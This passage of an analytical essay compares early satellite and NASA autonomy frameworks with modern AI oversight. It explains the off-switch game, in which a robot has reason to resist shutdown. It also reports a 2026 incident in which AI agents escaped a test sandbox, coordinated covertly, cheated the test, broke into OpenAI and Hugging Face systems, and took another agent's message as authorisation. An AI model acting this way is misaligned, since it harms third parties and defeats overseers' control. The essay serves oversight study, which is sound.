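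METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Readers therefore have an independent judgement but can check only part of the reasoning behind it.

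### Anticipation or influence?

Some later work descends from the early scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents, traces levels of automation from Sheridan and Verplank through Parasuraman and colleagues to the levels for self-driving cars. It then adopts the five levels from Feng and colleagues. Article 14 also takes the term "automation bias" from psychology, where researchers studying pilots and automated cockpits brought it into use in the 1990s.

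The link to the power and spacecraft work is much weaker. None of the 44 references in Feng and colleagues' paper is by Sheridan or about spacecraft or NASA's power systems. Their starting definition of autonomy came from robotics, so older ideas may have reached them indirectly, but it was TrustX that placed their levels in Sheridan's line of work. Anthropic's February study lists Feng and colleagues and Morris and colleagues among the work that helped frame it, but nothing from the space programmes. The Act and the Directive do not cite these projects either, though that means less because laws and military directives seldom cite engineering papers.

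Even the early projects have few documented links to one another. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls cite only two contractor reports on their own test bed, and Marshall included no reference list. They may have known the undersea scale, which was well known among engineers, but these documents contain no evidence that they did.

Independent rediscovery is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the similarities. Anyone who lets a person take over part of an automatic system has to decide what happens to the rest, and the possible answers are limited. Some similarities also appear because we look for them, since a search through enough old projects will turn up a forerunner of almost any modern idea. The case that early engineers anticipated later questions is strongest where they had the same problem for the same reason and built something to solve it, as with taking over one switch, and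 weak where only a detail matches, such as the six months of records.

These systems anticipated later questions of oversight but did not influence later designers, who therefore did not learn from their mistakes or their solutions. A developer who adds an approval screen to an AI agent this year and a takeover button the next could easily end up with mismatched screens like those Marshall's operators had.

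## What did the early frameworks leave out?

These early projects offer developers little help with several problems that matter now. Some of the gaps hardly mattered for the machines of the time, but others could have caused trouble even in 1981.

### Faults that nobody had listed

Marshall's Level 5 satellite had to cope only with faults that engineers had listed in advance. NASA's space station contract with Imamura and colleagues likewise called for "a comprehensive list of all potential faults" and activities that could stop the power system from doing its job. They covered the solar panels, batteries, converters, switches and cables, but left out faults in the computers and their circuits. This was a large omission, because computers would run much of the automation. When NASA flew the Remote Agent in 1999, a fault in its own software stopped it.

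Testing had a similar limit. Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe hand-operated switches that engineers wired into the power test bed to create short circuits. These switches are a good way to check that the system copes with a short circuit in a particular place, but the engineers who choose where to put them probably have the same ideas about what might fail as the engineers who design the response.

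People had to handle anything that was not on the list. Imamura and colleagues named anomaly handling as a candidate for expert systems, but mainly to help people on the ground assess problems that were not urgent. Such programs help most with new problems that resemble old ones. The Air Force's plan had a more basic weakness. A Level 5 satellite had to last up to six months without its ground stations, which an enemy might have destroyed, and nobody could deal with an unlisted fault during that time.

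A system can often respond to a fault that is not on its list, because it can react to a symptom without knowing the cause. A remote power controller trips when the current is too high, whether the cause is a worn cable, a dropped tool or something engineers did not anticipate. Marshall also wanted satellites to forecast faults from changes in temperature and electrical behaviour, and to confine a fault's effects to the subsystem where it began if that subsystem had enough spares. These measures cover many unlisted hardware faults but do much less for software, where a wrong result can look like a right one. If a program points an antenna at the wrong ground station, for example, the current may still be normal.

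### Who could raise the level?

The 1981 goals allowed for giving a satellite more autonomy after launch. Marshall wanted designs that left room for further autonomous functions, and software that the ground could reprogram. He also wanted engineers to validate the autonomy on the ground, verify it in orbit and determine its margin. But he did not specify who would approve an increase, how good the test results had to be, or who could reverse the change if it went badly.

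He was equally vague about decisions that shorten a satellite's life. In a severe conflict, he wrote, "one may choose" to accept a shorter working life in return for the best possible performance. He did not say whether "one" meant a commander, a ground controller or the satellite itself, which at Level 5 would already manage its own spares and fuel. If a satellite burned its last fuel to stay useful for another week of war, that fuel could not be replaced afterward.

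Above Level 5 there were no controls to be vague about, since the policy goals stop there.

Marshall had reasonable grounds for leaving this out. He called the document an initial version and invited corrections. He also wrote the goals for use in purchasing contracts, with each mission selecting those that applied to it. The buyer would therefore set the level before launch, and the military chain of command would presumably take over afterwards. Detailed controls for Level 10 would have been speculation about a machine nobody could build. These are good reasons where the level is set by contract, but weaker ones for changes after launch, which reprogrammable software would make easy.

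In the 1983 study, NASA's power engineers left the required level of autonomy to the people planning the whole station and took it as an input. A Jet Propulsion Laboratory project offered those planners a method for finding the best mix of people and machines for each job, on the ground or in orbit, within limits on cost, safety, weight, power and reliability. The method could show that a machine would do a job more cheaply, but the planners would still have to decide who had the authority to assign the job to the machine.

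### People outside the control room

Marshall's goals do not mention legal responsibility for what a satellite does by itself. One goal requires a satellite to be able to make an evasive manoeuvre and then return to its normal orbit. The satellite could damage another country's satellite while avoiding an approaching object. Marshall limited the manoeuvre's effects on the satellite's own mission, but set no goal for avoiding nearby satellites or warning their operators.

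Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite is liable for damage the satellite does to another state's satellite in orbit if the state, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. An engineering document did not need to repeat this rule. But it is harder to show that a person was at fault when no person chose the manoeuvre, and the engineers planning for such manoeuvres were well placed to point this out.

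Marshall invited comments from the Air Force's space staff, the Aerospace Corporation, industrial suppliers, and working groups that NASA and the Air Force shared. The satellites' users appear mainly in a goal called transparency, which meant that they should not notice the autonomous functions, except perhaps during a recovery or a change of orbit. This would save users trouble, but a ship's crew whose navigation signal had become less accurate might have preferred to know, and the satellite reported its own actions to the ground stations.

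Dorais and colleagues gave more thought to people near the machine. They wanted the systems on a Mars base to operate safely around people and cooperate with them. They meant the crew and ground staff, who would be almost everyone the machines could affect. The same was true of the power test bed. Leaving out other people is more serious for military satellites, whose users could be anywhere in the world.

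### Could an authorised person misuse the system?

The 1981 goals required a satellite to restore its functions once a hostile threat had passed. But Marshall did not discuss a person with valid access and bad intentions, or an intruder using stolen access.

At Levels 0 and 1, a satellite cannot validate the commands it receives. At Level 4 it may check changes to its command sequences for errors of parity (a simple test for garbled data), sign, logic and timing, but a harmful order in the correct form would pass all of these checks. Marshall wanted the satellite to manage its fuel during autonomous manoeuvres so that it would last for its planned lifetime, but he set no such goal for manoeuvres ordered from the ground. An operator could therefore tell it to empty its tanks. Executive control makes this worse, because a hostile person on the ground can do more damage with a satellite that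 obeys more reliably.

The power test bed was no better protected. Operators entered the priority of their own requests, and Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe no check of the operators' identity.

The Air Force probably dealt with insiders in other ways, such as vetting its staff, guarding its control rooms and encrypting its command links. A test bed in a NASA laboratory may hardly have needed a password. A satellite that ran further checks on valid orders might also reject a genuine one in wartime, which is a good reason not to build one. One compromise would be to require a second person's approval for the few orders that nobody can undo, such as using the last of the fuel, and have the satellite carry out all others immediately.

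### A reason to avoid the off switch

The early documents treat a loss of control as a fault that stops the ground's command from getting through. They do not consider a machine that is working properly and avoids correction because correction would interfere with its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

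Only level 10 of the 1981 scale comes close to describing such a machine. Marshall wrote that the system "will strive to maximize system utility". He may have meant only that it should stay as useful as possible. But if a spacecraft chose whichever plan had the highest utility score, and being switched off scored zero, it could choose a plan that blocked commands from the ground.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot has an action it could take, and it can do one of three things:

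- take the action immediately, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the person, with being switched off worth 0. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the person, but it is uncertain about U, which might be negative. In the simplest version, the person knows U and allows the action only if it is worth more than nothing. Waiting is then at least as good as either alternative:

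E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The left side is the value of waiting, because the person keeps the good outcomes and turns the bad ones into 0. The right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two choices.

Suppose the robot gives the action a probability of 0.6 of being worth +10 and a probability of 0.4 of being worth −10.

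| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts immediately | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a person who is wrong 20 per cent of the time | 6 − 10 × 0.2 | 4 |
| Defers to a person who is wrong half the time | 6 − 10 × 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows use a general result. If the person errs at a rate e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth:

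0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is better than acting immediately only when e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's best guess, to act, is wrong. Because the good and bad outcomes are equally large here, the robot gains by deferring only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would. If it were 95 per cent sure that the action was good, the person would have to be wrong less than 5 per cent of the time for deferring to help.

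A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off. But a robot that underestimates an adult's judgement has the same reason to ignore the switch when the adult uses it.

They also worked out a version in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is then:

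Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. E[π′] is how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is the benefit of corrections that depend on what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random. So a robot that treats the off switch as only a random interruption has no reason to preserve it.

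### How this differs from the planner that refused

Kant, the planner on the power test bed, could also refuse a person's request, but it followed a fixed rule about priorities. As Dugal-Whitehead and Walls describe it, the procedure doesn't estimate how often operators make mistakes or compare outcomes with Kant running to outcomes with it switched off. An operator could learn the rule, predict a refusal and enter a higher priority number.

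The robot in the game bypasses a person because it calculates that the person's judgement is too unreliable. A number on the screen will not change that, and arguing may not help either, because the argument comes from the same person whose judgement the robot has rated unreliable. A fixed rule can also be wrong, but people can inspect and rewrite it.

### Objections to the off-switch game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the model's bell curve and its particular formula for human error are usually unrealistic. It replaces them with a result that covers any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the model more general without changing its basic message.

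Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged more serious limits themselves. Their game has only one decision, and the robot learns about U only from the person's use of the switch. A robot that could learn from other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then choose for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is about players who cannot see everything. For example, a machine may have detected that a temperature sensor is faulty, while its operator sees only the alarming reading. The operator may then stop a good action for sensible reasons, which counts the same as a mistake in the machine's calculation. This could happen often with more intelligent machines, because they may have a lot of information that their operators lack.

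The paper also cites two older objections. One is the "problem of fully updated deference". A machine that has learned all it can from people may still be uncertain, but it has no further reason to wait for them. The other, from Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), concerns mistakes by the designers. If they leave the true value of an outcome off the list of values the machine considers possible, the machine can become confident in a wrong answer and stop treating the switch as useful information.

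The game therefore does not give designers a complete way to keep a machine correctable, but it does show that "the ground keeps control" is an assumption about the machine's goals as well as its wiring. The assumption was reasonable for Kant and the satellites of 1981 because they did not search for ways to keep running.

### Actions that nobody had listed

The early designers also took for granted that a machine could perform only a fixed set of actions. A remote power controller could open or close a circuit and report on it, and a satellite could act only through its thrusters, switches and instruments. Engineers worried about whether the machine would choose the right action from that set, and had little reason to consider what it might do outside it.

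OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what can happen without such a list. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents escaped, communicated with each other through unauthorized channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack either company, and they were mainly looking for a way to cheat on the test.

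In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research found that the agents had used a shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. About 1,200 agents worked together, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

Imamura and colleagues defined a fault as an interruption of service. By that definition, an agent can be free of faults while it breaks into another company's computers, because it is still working on its task. Level 8 of the 1981 scale doesn't fit much better, because it treats hidden design errors as dangers that the spacecraft has to survive. The agents found hidden errors in the systems around them and used those errors to get out.

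Part of the trouble was that the agents had no good way to give up. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among these. A spacecraft that can't carry out its plan can go into safe mode. Similarly, OpenAI now wants to train its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible.

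The question of who may give orders also came up when one agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first treated this as authorisation. A satellite that checks only the form of a command could make the same mistake. Some other agents refused to take part.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have prevented much of this, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later found that, in the same kind of test, a model's rate of attacks on the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it had improved that monitoring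 with the benefit of hindsight, so the version it had in July might have been slower.

An internal team had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to raise an alarm, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Marshall's goals lacked something close to the rule about who may approve a restart.

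The inquiry shows how hard it is to keep an audit trail useful at this scale. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that they did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed. METR's chief scientist described the AI's analysis as very credulous about the agents' own explanations, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

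OpenAI also set the terms of the inquiry, asking the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the activity had begun in May (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face and everyone else who might want to know what had happened were outside the operating team. Suhas Subramanyam, a US congressman, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents was still voluntary, which he called a big problem. He supports a proposed law that would require a way to shut down dangerous models.

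The July incident was unusually large, but there had been others like it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments, and others had made up results or tried to hide what they had done. This count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out the incidents nobody noticed and the many tasks that went normally.

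### Were the gaps mistakes?

The main defence of the early schemes is that they suited the machines they were designed for. Engineers knew every part of a satellite's power system, how each part usually failed and what each switch could do, so they could work through a list of faults and test the response to each one. If somebody later applies the same approach to a general AI system, which has learned its behaviour from data and can write its own programs, by this argument that is their mistake and not a flaw in the early schemes.

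"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives this defence some support. It shows that designers can make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain of its judgement, but that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. People can keep control of a switch that only opens and closes with almost no loss of usefulness, but the loss is likely to be much greater for an agent with thousands of possible actions.

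This is a good answer to the complaints about off switches and unlisted actions. It also partly justifies relying on lists of faults, though not the decision to leave the computers off the list. It does little to address the other gaps, because a satellite made entirely of familiar parts still flies near other countries' satellites, an operator with valid access can misuse it, and somebody has to approve an increase in its autonomy.

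The scale also included machines beyond those this defence describes. Engineers could test a Level 5 system against a list of faults, but nobody could write such a list for Level 10, which Marshall placed on the same scale. Showing that a satellite met Level 5 would have taught engineers very little about how to test or control a spacecraft at Level 10.
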